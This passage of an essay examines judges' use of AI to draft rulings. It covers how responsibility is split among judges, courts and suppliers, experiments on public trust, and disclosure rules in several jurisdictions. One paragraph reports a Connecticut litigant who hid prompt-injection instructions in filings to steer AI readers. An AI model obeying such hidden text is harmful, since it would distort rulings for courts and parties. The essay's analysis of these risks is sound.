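It does not improve the judge's ability to explain the decision. The Colombian court tested that ability more directly, by asking the judge. An inspector or a senior colleague could do the same with a small random sample of signed decisions, asking why the losing side's main argument had failed. A judge who had thought about the case should be able to answer without notes if asked within a few days. Courts that treat deliberation as strictly secret, as Chubut's does, would probably refuse to allow this.

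### The case against

Full responsibility is fair only if the signer could have prevented the error. Preventing it requires time to check the draft, the knowledge to recognise a fault, and some say over the tool. Courts can take away all three while leaving the rule on responsibility unchanged.

In the first half of 2026, the courts that hear disputes with the government in Argentina's Río Negro province produced 4,373 decisions, 3,461 of them (79 percent) with AI assistance. The judges remain responsible for every decision, according to BarilocheOpina's *Río Negro* (2026). The figure doesn't show how much of each text the tool wrote or how long a judge spent on it. But when a court plans its workload around such a tool, it also sets roughly how much checking its judges can do.

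Spanish judges are also debating this. Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026), in *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, a bulletin from a judges' association, discuss how assistance can turn into delegation without the judge noticing. Piñeiro Vilas proposes that judicial independence should include "cognitive independence", a judge's actual capacity to form their own view. On this account, a judge who can formally reject a draft but lacks the time or knowledge to assess it isn't fully independent. It would be odd to blame that judge fully for the draft.

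Some faults are almost invisible to the person who signs. Diario Judicial reports that a Connecticut court sanctioned a litigant who had hidden instructions in court filings. This is called prompt injection, and the hidden text is meant to steer any AI system that reads the document. A judge who reads the same filing on paper may see nothing unusual. Both the supplier of the AI tool and the court that bought it can test for this.

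Losano (2026) asks whether the judge who signs an AI-drafted ruling or the producer of the program should be liable for its errors. If the judge is always liable, the producer and the court's managers have less reason to prevent errors, though they can often do so with less work than judges can. In a court where 300 judges each sign nine decisions a day for 200 days a year, one extra minute of checking on each of the 540,000 decisions would take 9,000 hours. Suppose the drafting tool regularly drops the second of two defences, and a 500-hour test would have found this before the court started using it. A rule that blames only judges encourages the court to skip the test and rely on judges to check. In practice, the judges won't do the extra checking either, because each sees only an occasional missing defence and can't know that it is part of a pattern.

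Testing of this kind is possible for some tools. Prometea, which the public prosecutor's office of the city of Buenos Aires has developed since 2017, sorts repetitive cases and suggests an outcome from a fixed list. Giammalva Bonfigli reports that its suggestions were right 96 percent of the time after human review, and that it helped staff get through 1,000 files in 45 days instead of 174. Wrong choices from a list are easier to count than faults in a model's free text, so courts have reason to test free-text tools more before giving them to judges.

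This argument can go too far. Richeri didn't need technical knowledge to notice a chatbot addressing him in the middle of a judgment. Wingate's chambers could have found out in minutes that the case didn't exist. If judges could blame the supplier for errors like these, they would have less reason to read what they sign. The argument is strongest for errors that careful reading wouldn't reveal, and for judges who have no time to read carefully.

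### Brazil's rule

Brazil's rule helps test both arguments because it covers tools that judges choose and tools that courts choose for them. Under the National Council of Justice's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), judges who buy a commercial model for themselves remain "fully responsible for the decisions made and the information they contain."

Ferrari, the federal judge in Rio de Janeiro, says this makes the judge the guarantor. She reads the resolution as giving judges a reason to prefer the courts' own systems, because it makes them fully liable when they use private tools and has no equivalent rule for the courts' systems.

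The text doesn't support this. Article 20, which covers systems that courts procure, repeats almost word for word that the judge "shall remain fully responsible," so a judge gains no protection from using a model the court has bought. The incentive is doubtful anyway, because the resolution allows private subscriptions only where the court offers no suitable tool. The judges liable for using private tools therefore have no suitable court system to switch to, though the rule might discourage them from using AI or push their court to provide something better.

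Holding a judge fully responsible for a draft written with a private tool is fairly easy to defend. The judge chose the model, decided which cases to use it for, wrote the instructions and could have done without it. The judge can't see why the model makes a particular mistake, but that is a good reason to be careful, and the resolution bars private models from the uses it classes as high-risk. The training that such judges must complete also helps, because it means they have at least heard that the tool can invent cases.

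The same rule is harder to defend for tools that courts procure. The court picks the supplier, negotiates the contract and decides what the system may read. The judge may have little say beyond whether to use it, and refusing makes it harder to keep up with a backlog like Brazil's. Nine decisions per working day leaves about 53 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, and that time must also cover hearings and the judge's other work. Telling judges they are fully responsible doesn't give them more time to check each draft.

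The resolution doesn't leave courts and suppliers alone, though, and this weakens the charge that such rules let everyone but the judge off. A court that develops or buys a system has to:

- appoint people to monitor it and publish reports on how it works,
- record how much human supervision contributed to the results, if the system is high-risk,
- carry out a continuing impact assessment of any high-risk system and publish the findings,
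- correct or suspend a system that turns out to be discriminatory, and shut it down if the bias can't be removed.

The resolution also bans systems that leave the user no way to review or change a proposed result. Suppliers have to protect the data, provide documentation and accept external audits if asked. Contracts must allow for penalties if a supplier ignores Brazilian law or court decisions.

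These duties address the problem at its source, but they don't reduce the judge's responsibility. Suppose a court skips its monitoring, its drafting tool starts to leave out a common defence, and a judge signs 40 rulings without noticing. The court has broken its duties, and the judge remains fully responsible for all 40 rulings. A losing party can see the judge's name on the ruling and appeal. It is much harder for the party to discover that the monitoring report is missing, and doing so gains them nothing unless the court's failure to monitor counts as a reason to reopen the case.

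A fairer rule would keep the judge's full legal ownership of the decision, so that the parties know whom to appeal against, and divide the blame according to who could have prevented the error. A judge who signs a chatbot's stray line, or a list of plaintiffs that doesn't match the complaint, should answer for it personally. When the same omission appears in the rulings of many judges who used the same tool, the court that approved it and the company that supplied it should be questioned first. The 40 losing parties should also be told about the fault, because most of them won't have noticed it either.

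## How AI drafting affects public trust

Judges have relied on clerks' drafts for decades, but this doesn't show the public accepts the practice, because people who assume judges write their own opinions can't object to clerks drafting them.

None of the experiments described below tested how people react when they learn that a clerk wrote an opinion, which makes the results harder to interpret. If people would also think less of a ruling because a clerk drafted it, part of any negative reaction to AI drafting is a reaction to delegation.

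People are wary of AI in courts when surveys ask about it in general terms. The National Center for State Courts surveyed 1,000 registered voters in 2025, and 51 percent chose a statement that AI will hurt state courts, partly by raising the risk of mistakes that judges and staff can't always catch, according to Law360's *Judges On AI*. The margin of error is about three points, so this may not be a majority. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a representative German survey of 71 possible uses of AI, in which people saw deciding legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit to society.

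AI in a court could mean a chatbot that explains forms or a system that sentences people to prison, and the difference matters to the public. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that people tend to be more supportive where AI adds to human ability than where it seems to replace human judgment. Experiments are more useful here than general surveys because they can specify what the AI does.

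### Algorithms in place of judges

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) had 1,710 Americans each read one of three stories, in which a man named John Smith is refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, refused bail, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm made the decision, whether Smith got a hearing, and whether an outsider could follow the reasoning. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. A second experiment, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story.

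| Change to the procedure | 2020 experiment | 2021 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Outsiders can follow the reasoning | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Participants in the 2021 experiment rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and clear reasoning about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. They gave human judges who offered both a higher rating.

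The researchers also estimated why people rated the algorithm as less fair than the judge. Doubts about its accuracy explained about 29 percent of the gap, and doubts about its thoroughness about 27 percent. Beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective explained 12 percent, and beliefs about whether John felt he had a chance to put his case explained only 2 percent. These estimates depend on the untestable assumption that no hidden factor shaped both people's beliefs about the decision-maker and their fairness ratings. Still, participants apparently doubted the algorithm's accuracy more than the judge's, even though the stories described the two as equally accurate.

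These experiments predate ChatGPT, and Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia didn't test AI as an aid to a judge. Experiments that keep a human in the procedure are more relevant to drafting, because a judge who signs a model's draft is still in charge, at least formally.

### When a judge keeps the final word

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments with 7,651 participants. Some read about a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final authority. Overall, this arrangement closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed fully among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

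Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, came closer to isolating the effect of authorship. They showed 264 people a legal decision and varied who they said had made it. People rated the decision as less fair when they thought an AI had made it, but they rated a decision by a human and an AI together about as fair as a human one. If the three groups were equal, each had 88 people, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so the study could easily have missed a smaller penalty for AI help.

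A larger study, *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025), found a smaller penalty. It recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Each read about a judge who made a bail or sentencing decision by relying on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. Participants rated the judge on two five-point scales and picked words from a list to describe what they had read, with each positive word scored +1 and each negative word −1.

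| What the judge relied on | Legitimacy | Procedural fairness | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise alone | 3.32 | 3.44 | 7.20 |
| Expertise and an AI tool | 3.24 | 3.35 | 5.59 |
| AI tool alone | 3.14 | 3.21 | 1.41 |

Using AI as an aid lowered the legitimacy score by 0.08 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The word scores differed much more. One reason may be that the legitimacy scale consists mostly of statements about judges in general, such as "Judges are fair and impartial", and a story about one judge is unlikely to change those general views. The word list probably better reflects what people thought of this judge. Even on that measure, most of the decline came when the judge relied entirely on AI.

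There is only weak evidence for Fine and colleagues' suggestion that Black participants were more open to AI in court than others were. Black participants gave judges higher legitimacy ratings overall, but the effect of AI on those ratings didn't differ significantly between racial groups. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues found that human review reassured Black liberals less than any other group, which suggests the opposite. Courts therefore have little evidence that AI would win over people who distrust their judges.

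In *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?*, by Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues, 2,246 people from a nationally representative sample in Kenya each judged four short cases. In one, the government bans riding motorcycle taxis in shopping malls to protect shoppers, and a man rides one into a mall to stop a violent attack. The court then rules on whether he broke the rule, "guided by legal research performed by" either a legal researcher or "a special computer program". Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the decision was legitimate.

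Courts that used the program received an average rating of 3.49, compared with 3.51 for those that used the human researcher. The data were about 25 times more likely if the type of assistant made no difference than if it did. People cared more about how the court read the rule, giving 3.59 to rulings that followed its purpose and 3.40 to rulings that followed its wording. The program did slightly worse in one of the four cases, but with four comparisons there is nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one such result by luck.

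The Kenyan and American results may not conflict. Fine and colleagues compared a judge who had an AI tool with a judge who had no help, whereas both courts in the Kenyan study had help. Some of the American penalty could therefore reflect the judge's need for help, and a judge who relied on a clerk might have faced it too. The tasks also differed, and advice on bail or a sentence affects the outcome more directly than legal research does.

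None of these studies varies only the drafting. To do that, researchers could give every participant the same ruling and the same account of a judge who heard the parties and decided the case alone, then tell one group that the judge wrote the reasons, another that a clerk did, and a third that a language model did. Any drop in trust from the first group to the second would be the effect of delegation, and any drop from the second to the third would be the effect of using a machine. A fourth group could be told nothing about who wrote the reasons, since most litigants now aren't told.

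### The cost of telling people

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on trust in people such as supervisors, professors and analysts, and in organisations such as investment funds. Those who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who didn't. The difference appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it was smaller but still present among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate.

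Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed the output, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell furthest when someone other than the user revealed the AI use.

This seems to conflict with the finding that even slight human review makes an AI-assisted court look as fair as a human one. People's expectations may explain the difference. Participants in the court experiments read about a procedure that gave AI an official role, whereas a professor or analyst who admits to using AI changes how people see work they had assumed was that person's own. A signed opinion looks more like the second case, because most readers think the judge wrote it. If so, the court experiments understate how much trust a judge would lose by disclosing an AI draft. But neither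 the abstract nor the university's account lists judges among the people studied, and a court's authority may reduce the loss.

The results give a judge who cares only about trust a reason to keep quiet. Suppose that disclosing costs 6 points of trust on some scale and exposure by someone else costs 10, both invented numbers. The judge does better by staying silent if:

chance of exposure < cost of disclosing ÷ cost of exposure = 6 ÷ 10 = 60 percent

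The chance that any single ruling will be exposed as AI-drafted is probably small. But a judge who signs 200 AI drafts a year without disclosing it, each with a 1 percent chance of exposure, has an 87 percent chance that at least one will come out. People who read about it will then wonder about the other 199. The public may also lose trust in colleagues who never used AI, though the judge has no particular reason to consider that harm when deciding whether to disclose.

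The trust penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as AI becomes ordinary, but Schilke and Reimann say in University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* that nobody knows whether it will. Whether courts should have to disclose AI drafting also depends on what the parties are entitled to know, regardless of how disclosure affects the court's popularity.

### Trust and trustworthiness

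Trust is people's confidence in a court, and trustworthiness is whether the court deserves that confidence. People can trust a court that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does, and nearly all of the experiments measure only trust.

Suppose two courts use the same drafting model, but one judge spends an hour checking each draft against the record while the other glances at it and signs. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues' result suggests that the public would see both courts as about as fair as one without AI, although the second would let far more errors through. They call this danger "human-washing", meaning that token oversight can make a flawed automated process look legitimate.

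Participants were apparently told how much the human did, so ignorance doesn't fully explain why it made little difference to them. They may have cared mainly about who had the authority to decide, or they may not have realised how much a quick review misses, which even judges find hard to estimate. People do sometimes care about the amount of review, though. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, studied decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees, and found the highest fairness ratings for machine predictions with a high level of human involvement.

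A court could also raise its fairness ratings without becoming fairer. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that clear reasoning raises these ratings, but they warn that a system could offer long hearings that never change the result, or soothing explanations that aren't true. Language models make such explanations easy to produce, because a model can write clear reasons for a decision it had no part in making. Higher ratings from clear reasoning are good news only if the reasons given are the actual reasons for the decision.

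A judge who decides a case carefully, has a model draft the reasons, checks every citation and discloses the model's role may be trusted less than a colleague who uses a model without this care and doesn't disclose it. A court that measured its judges only by public trust would then reward the less careful one.

Researchers could test whether people still accept AI drafting when they know more about it. They could tell participants how long the judge spent on the draft, how many serious errors an audit had found in similar rulings, and how many a judge working with a clerk would have made. If participants still accepted the practice, that would be stronger evidence of trust than acceptance from people told only that a judge reviewed the draft. If they stopped accepting it, their earlier ratings depended on not having this information.

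### Persuasive opinions and human hearings

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, expects most of the public's unease to pass. In an essay on AI judges, which he excerpts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Kenya Survey*, he argues that people may come to find them more credible than human judges. Litigants needn't fear that an AI judge is friends with the other side's lawyer or wants to be re-elected. It can explain its reasons in detail, and its arguments will become more persuasive as the technology improves. He adds that people often come to accept inventions that first shocked them, such as life insurance and in vitro fertilisation. Many also resent the courts for being slow and expensive, so a system that fixed this would win support whatever people thought of it in principle. He thinks this argument applies even more strongly to judges who only use AI as an aid.

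Some of the evidence supports him. People in the robot court experiments seemed more worried about accuracy and thoroughness, which courts can measure and improve, than about whether the decision-maker understood John. The Kenyan participants, whose courts have a backlog of about 500,000 cases, didn't mind the computer program.

Volokh's argument is weakest where it relies on persuasion. A model can write a convincing opinion for either side of a close case, and Röttger and colleagues found that the more AI writing distorted the writer's views, the more it persuaded readers. If people judge AI by how well its opinions read, their trust will grow as the prose improves, even if the decisions do not. Volokh's prediction could therefore come true without giving anyone a reason to trust the courts more. His points about cost and speed avoid this problem because litigants can tell whether a case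 took two months or two years.

Another reply applies however good the opinions are. Volokh acknowledges that some people think human dignity requires other humans to hear their claims. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller held that adjudication is distinguished by how the affected party takes part, presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a decision in their favour, and that anything that destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of the process. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, sees hearings as a way of respecting people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. On either account, speaking to something that can't take in an argument isn't a hearing, even if the result is accurate.

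Participants in the robot court experiments didn't seem to share this view. A hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.36 points when a human decided and by about 0.23 when an algorithm did, and the difference between these increases could easily be due to chance. But these ratings can't refute Fuller or Waldron, whose claims are about what litigants are owed. People might be satisfied with less than they are owed, especially if they don't know what the machine does with their words.

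The dignity argument applies more strongly to some uses of AI drafting than to others. A judge who reads the briefs, listens to the parties, decides, and then has a model write up the reasons has given the parties a human hearing. The objection is stronger if the judge knows the losing side's argument only from the model's summary. It is strongest where the model proposes the result, because the arguments may never have reached a person who could be persuaded by them. Judge Schlegel's idea that a human being should struggle with the case leads to roughly the same distinction, as does asking whether the judge decided before or after the draft was written.

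### People who have lost a real case

Participants in vignette studies spend a few minutes reading about a case that doesn't affect them. In the robot court experiments, around a fifth couldn't correctly recall whether John had been given a hearing. Someone who has just lost custody of a child or a claim for unpaid wages won't forget whether they had one. Real litigants may also care about things the vignettes leave out, such as whether the opinion answered their best argument or got their name right.

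Experiment participants read that an algorithm was involved before they rate the procedure, but a litigant may accept a ruling and discover months later that a model wrote it, perhaps because a lawyer found an invented case. That resembles exposure by a third party, which reduced trust the most in Schilke and Reimann's experiments. A litigant who lost also has a motive to blame the AI, or may care so much about the result that the drafter hardly matters. Vignettes can't show which reaction would dominate, even when the party in them loses, as John always did in Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's study.

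Pakistan's trial courts provide evidence from real cases, though not about what litigants think. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges to receive an AI assistant with training in how to use it, the assistant with only general training on technology and law, or the general training alone. Judges who had the assistant used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and support drafting. A detector classified more of the text in their later opinions as AI-generated than in those of judges without it.

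In a district with a typical share of judges who had both the assistant and the specific training, courts resolved about 1,848 (6.3 percent) more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly. The drop is mildly reassuring, because outrage at AI-assisted rulings might have led to more appeals. But an appeal costs money, and people usually bring one because they think they can win. Someone who felt cheated but had no lawyer would look the same in the records as someone who was satisfied. The researchers surveyed the judges, not the parties, and a party who didn't know about the assistant couldn't have appealed because of it.

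A court that already uses AI for some drafts could assign eligible cases at random to AI or ordinary drafting, with the judge deciding each case before drafting begins, and survey the losing parties a few weeks after the ruling. It could ask whether they understood why they lost, whether the court had dealt with their main argument, and whether they thought the process was fair. To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the American penalty for AI help, the court would need nearly 400 replies from each group. If a quarter of the losing parties replied, that would take about 3,200 rulings.

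The court would also have to decide when to tell the parties which group they were in. Asking about their trust both before and after telling them would show how much of it depended on not knowing. The earlier answers would probably make the court look better, but it should rely on the later ones.

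## Telling the public that AI was used

A court can disclose its use of AI by posting a general notice, publishing a list of the tools its judges may use, adding a sentence to a ruling, or printing the judge's questions and the model's answers. A general notice is the easiest to issue, but it gives someone who has just lost a case the least information about that case.

### From a notice to a transcript

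The judiciary of England and Wales issued a general notice on October 9, 2026. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* allows AI to support judges' decisions but not replace them. Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026) reports that judges must review and approve every AI output they use, and may use only approved tools that keep data in the UK and have no web access. Pilots have covered tasks including summaries, transcripts, redaction, chronologies and document analysis. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that the statement also bans using AI to determine outcomes or displace judicial reasoning.

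The public can hold judges to these limits, but a litigant can't tell from the notice whether a judge used a summary tool on their own file. Honest judges could also disagree about whether the ban on displacing judicial reasoning covers a case where the judge settles on the grounds and a model writes them up.

Judges in England and Wales generally don't have to disclose in their rulings that they used AI. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), they are "not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work" behind a judgment.

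A register of tools is more specific. New York's state court system announced an AI policy for all its judges and staff in October 2025, with an appendix listing the products they may use (UCS, 2025). *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026) describes the May 2026 version. Microsoft's Azure AI Services and Copilot Chat were available, the paid version of Copilot was approved but not yet available, and a coding tool and a translation tool were limited to particular users or tasks. ChatGPT had been removed from the list, and the court system had blocked it on its own devices.

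A lawyer who reads this list can look up what Microsoft promises about confidentiality. But Copilot Chat can fix a comma or write an entire judgment, so the name doesn't show how a judge used it. A register also leaves out tools that staff use against the rules, such as the ChatGPT account used for Julien Neals's withdrawn opinion. In *Beyond chatbots*, Schwartz (2026) wants courts to publish what their legal AI products can do and what safeguards govern their use. She is a California trial judge with about 930 civil cases and a third of a research attorney's time, so she has good reason to want such tools to work. Parties in Los Angeles would learn much more from an entry for Learned Hand that read "drafts tentative rulings on civil motions" than from the product's name alone.

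Christopher McNall, a judge in the UK's tax tribunal, disclosed his use of AI in the ruling itself. The First-tier Tribunal's *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025) concerned eleven appeals against HMRC, the UK tax authority, involving about £15 million. The taxpayers wanted to see more of HMRC's documents, and McNall granted part of their request in August 2025. At the end of the decision, he wrote, "I have used AI in the production of this decision." He had used it principally to summarise the documents, had checked the summaries, and had done no legal research with it. He named the tool as Copilot Chat, which judges can use through a secure account. He also explained that he thought the case suitable because it was a procedural dispute that both sides had argued entirely in writing, and he didn't have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth.

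A party can act on a disclosure like this. The ruling sets out HMRC's grounds for opposing the request in four numbered points, which HMRC's lawyers could compare with their two submissions. If the ruling had left out a fifth point, they could reasonably have suspected that the AI had dropped it, and they would have had 56 days to ask for permission to appeal. They could have made the comparison without the disclosure, but they would have had less reason to.

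Even so, McNall's account leaves gaps. "Principally" allows for other uses, and he treated the summaries as a first draft without saying how much of their wording survived. The Philippine Supreme Court's framework of February 2026 asks for more. The law firm Cruz Marcelo reports that, where disclosure is appropriate, it must cover at least:

- the tool and its version,
- the purpose and extent of the use,
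- the level of human control,
- confirmation that the user has kept the output for possible inquiry,
- compliance with the framework's principles,
- a statement that the human user remains responsible.

McNall covered much of this a few months before the framework existed, but he didn't give a version number or say whether he had kept the summaries.

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, went further and published his prompts and the chatbots' answers in an appendix to his opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). A child had been hurt on an in-ground trampoline, and the installer's insurer refused to cover the claim. The Eleventh Circuit ruled for the insurer. Newsom agreed, but wrote separately about whether installing a trampoline counts as "landscaping", a term in the policy. Dictionaries hadn't settled the question for him, so one of his clerks asked ChatGPT for the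 word's ordinary meaning. They then asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, and ChatGPT answered yes. Google's Bard was less definite.

Readers can therefore object to the wording of the questions and try their own. Newsom suspected that asking directly about the trampoline might have been a mistake. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, the Eleventh Circuit had to decide whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier, took the money and left within about a minute had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the ordinary meaning of the phrase ten times each and printed all the responses, according to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*. The wording varied a little, but the substance was largely the same.

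Newsom could print everything because he asked only a few short questions. A judge who uploads a case file, asks for a chronology and sends a draft back six times would need an appendix longer than the ruling, and it might contain material that the court has sealed. But the appendix would let a losing party see something they otherwise can't, which is whether the judge told the model the result or asked the model for one.

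| Form | Example | What a losing party learns | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | England and Wales, October 2026 | What judges may use AI for | Whether their own judge used it |
| Register of tools | New York, May 2026 | Which products the court allows | What anyone used them for |
| Sentence in the ruling | McNall, August 2025 | What the judge says AI did | Which words came from the model |
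| Published prompts | Newsom, May 2024 | The questions and the answers | Any exchange the judge left out |

### California's "entirely"

In March 2025, the Judicial Council of California circulated a draft rule that would require courts to disclose AI use if its output made up "a substantial portion" of a written or visual work for the public (*Judicial Branch Administration*, 2025). Of the 19 responses, 12 asked for changes to the disclosure provisions. Some wanted courts to disclose every use, others wanted no disclosure requirement, and many asked what "substantial" meant. One asked whether it meant a percentage of the text or any important part, however short.

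The court system's AI task force decided it was too early to define the word and narrowed the duty instead, according to its report in the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025). Rule 10.430, in force since September 1, 2025, requires a label only if the final version "consists entirely of generative AI outputs" (Judicial Council of California, *Amendment to the California Rules of Court*, 2025). The label must name the system and explain how the court used it.

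If a court employee has a model write a 1,200-word guide to contesting an eviction and the court posts it unchanged, the guide needs a label. If the employee adds a 20-word sentence with the court's opening hours, the guide no longer needs a label because it no longer consists entirely of AI output, even though the model wrote 98 percent of it. The task force confirms this reading by describing the duty as covering content that no person has "created or edited".

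The rule therefore depends on whether someone changed the text, which does not reliably show whether anyone checked it. An employee who spends an hour verifying the guide and finds nothing to correct has to label it, but an employee who changes one comma without reading the rest does not.

The duty to disclose is even weaker for rulings. Rule 10.430 covers judges only outside their adjudicative role. Standard 10.80 covers their work on cases, but it directs them only to "consider whether to disclose" AI use in content for the public. Under these provisions, a judge could sign a ruling written entirely by a model and have no duty to mention it. The task force admits it may be hard to tell which provision applies when a staff attorney wrote part of the ruling.

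The task force left judges out because it thought the state's code of judicial ethics probably already forbids them to have AI decide issues or write their opinions, and that the ethics committees should settle the matter. If it is right, a judge who signs an opinion written by AI violates the code even if the AI use is disclosed. It's unclear how this applies to Los Angeles, where judges are testing a tool that drafts tentative rulings. Courts may adopt stricter policies than the rule requires, so any court that prefers the "substantial portion" test can still use it. *AI's impact in California courts* (Adams and Klein, 2026) describes a dispute between the state's judiciary and its legislature over AI in courts, including transparency.

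### The unpublished federal guidance

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to its courts on July 31, 2025, but didn't publish it. The public learned what was in it that October, when the head of the courts' administrative office described it in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley about the Neals and Wingate rulings. A spokesperson declined to release a copy, according to FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails*.

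According to the letter, the guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions to AI, recommends extreme caution with novel legal questions, and suggests that judges consider whether to disclose AI use. That is close to California's published standard, but because the federal guidance is secret, a litigant can't tell whether the advice to "consider" disclosure comes with examples or criteria. Courts in England and New York have published their guidance. The federal secrecy is hard to defend, because general advice about software reveals nothing about how a judge decided any particular case.

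The July 2025 guidance was still unpublished in September 2026, when Judge Sidney Thomas, chair of the judiciary's AI task force, spoke about the group's work. The 24-member task force has identified more than 60 issues. It has made 30 recommendations, one of which became the guidance, and may make more within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026) ("The US court system is preparing new rules on the use of AI"), which retells a Reuters report.

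Thomas also described everyday uses. In the Ninth Circuit, where people without lawyers filed 49 percent of appeals last year, AI turns handwritten filings into readable text. The Fifth, Sixth and Ninth Circuits use AI to check whether filings meet their technical requirements, and the clerk's office asks people to refile those that don't. A general notice would suit uses like these. Someone whose handwritten appeal was transcribed by AI might want to know, because one misread word can change an argument.

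### What parties and the public could do with it

Disclosure can help the parties by showing them where to look for errors. Suppose a court issues 1,000 rulings a year, 100 of them from AI drafts, and a serious error gets past the judge in 5 percent of the AI-drafted rulings and 1 percent of the others. A legal aid office with time to check 100 rulings would find about five errors if it could pick out the AI-drafted ones, and one or two if it had to choose at random. These numbers are invented. The benefit would shrink as the gap between the error rates narrowed, and it would disappear if judges reviewed AI drafts well enough to make the rates equal.

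The timing of disclosure also matters. After a final ruling, a party can usually only appeal, and at least one court, Chubut's highest, has held that breaking the rules on AI doesn't by itself void a judgment. California's civil courts post tentative rulings the day before the hearing and adopt them unless a party asks to argue, according to Kolmogorov Law's *New survey finds 73% of Californians unaware courts use AI* (2026). Disclosing AI use in the tentative ruling would inform the parties while the judge could still change the result, though they would have little time to check a ruling with 30 citations.

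The parties may also have a right to respond to AI output that a judge considers. In *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, Dixon, Goddard and colleagues (2025) warn that judges who get information, analysis or advice from AI risk relying on outside material that the parties had no chance to rebut. They note that local rules may require disclosure, and link disclosure to the ban on ex parte communication, which stops judges from discussing a case privately with one side or an outsider. In *Snell*, both sides had argued from dictionary definitions. If ChatGPT's answer had decided the case, the insurer would have lost because of evidence it first saw in the opinion. This argument is much weaker if the judge used AI only to tidy their own prose.

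The public also can't form a view on judges' use of AI without knowing about it. Kolmogorov Law, a Californian litigation firm, surveyed 400 adults in the state in April 2026 and found that 73 percent didn't know that courts there were using AI to summarise filings and draft tentative rulings. It also found that 91 percent thought courts should have to tell the parties, but this is weak evidence of how much people care, because respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. The firm's account of the law is also unreliable, because its press release wrongly says that rule 10.430 bans judges from drafting opinions with AI. But the finding that most people didn't know is plausible, given how little the counties testing Learned Hand have said.

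Schwartz argues that secrecy makes people suspicious, because they imagine uses worse than the real ones. HMRC, the tax authority in McNall's case, has faced such suspicion. Tom Elsbury, a tax specialist, noticed patterns in its letters refusing tax credits for research and suspected automation, so in December 2023 he asked HMRC how it used language models. HMRC first said it had the information but wouldn't release it, then refused to confirm or deny having it, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A tribunal later ordered HMRC to say whether it had used AI in these decisions, according to a Times of AI report on a Financial Times story. By then HMRC would have had trouble convincing the refused applicants that a person had written their letters.

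### Labels that mislead or say nothing

California's task force feared that a broad duty to disclose would make people distrust sound work. A staff attorney who uses the AI search in a reputable legal database may run no more risk than one who uses the ordinary search. Yet readers may take a label as a sign that no person was involved, even if the label explains otherwise. The trust experiments support this worry, since people who admitted even to AI proofreading were trusted less. McNall wrote that he had used AI mainly for summaries, but Irish Legal News ran the headline *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*.

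Courts can reduce the problem by disclosing only the uses that matter. Schwartz suggests that judges consider disclosure particularly when their use goes beyond what litigants might reasonably expect. Few litigants would expect to be told about a grammar checker, but most assume a person wrote the reasons. The test would therefore cover drafts written by a model but not most AI search. Its weakness is that people's expectations depend partly on what courts have told them, and a court that has kept quiet can't fairly claim everyone knew.

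Disclosure can also turn into boilerplate. If judges had to disclose every use, many would put one stock sentence in every ruling, such as "AI tools may have assisted in the preparation of this decision". With all 1,000 rulings labelled, the legal aid office would again be choosing at random. McNall wrote eight paragraphs about AI in the first ruling for which he used it, but he is unlikely to write eight in his fiftieth. A short form with fixed questions, like the Philippine list, would stay more informative. "Drafted the reasons" and "summarised the parties' submissions" are both brief, but a losing party would check different things after reading each.

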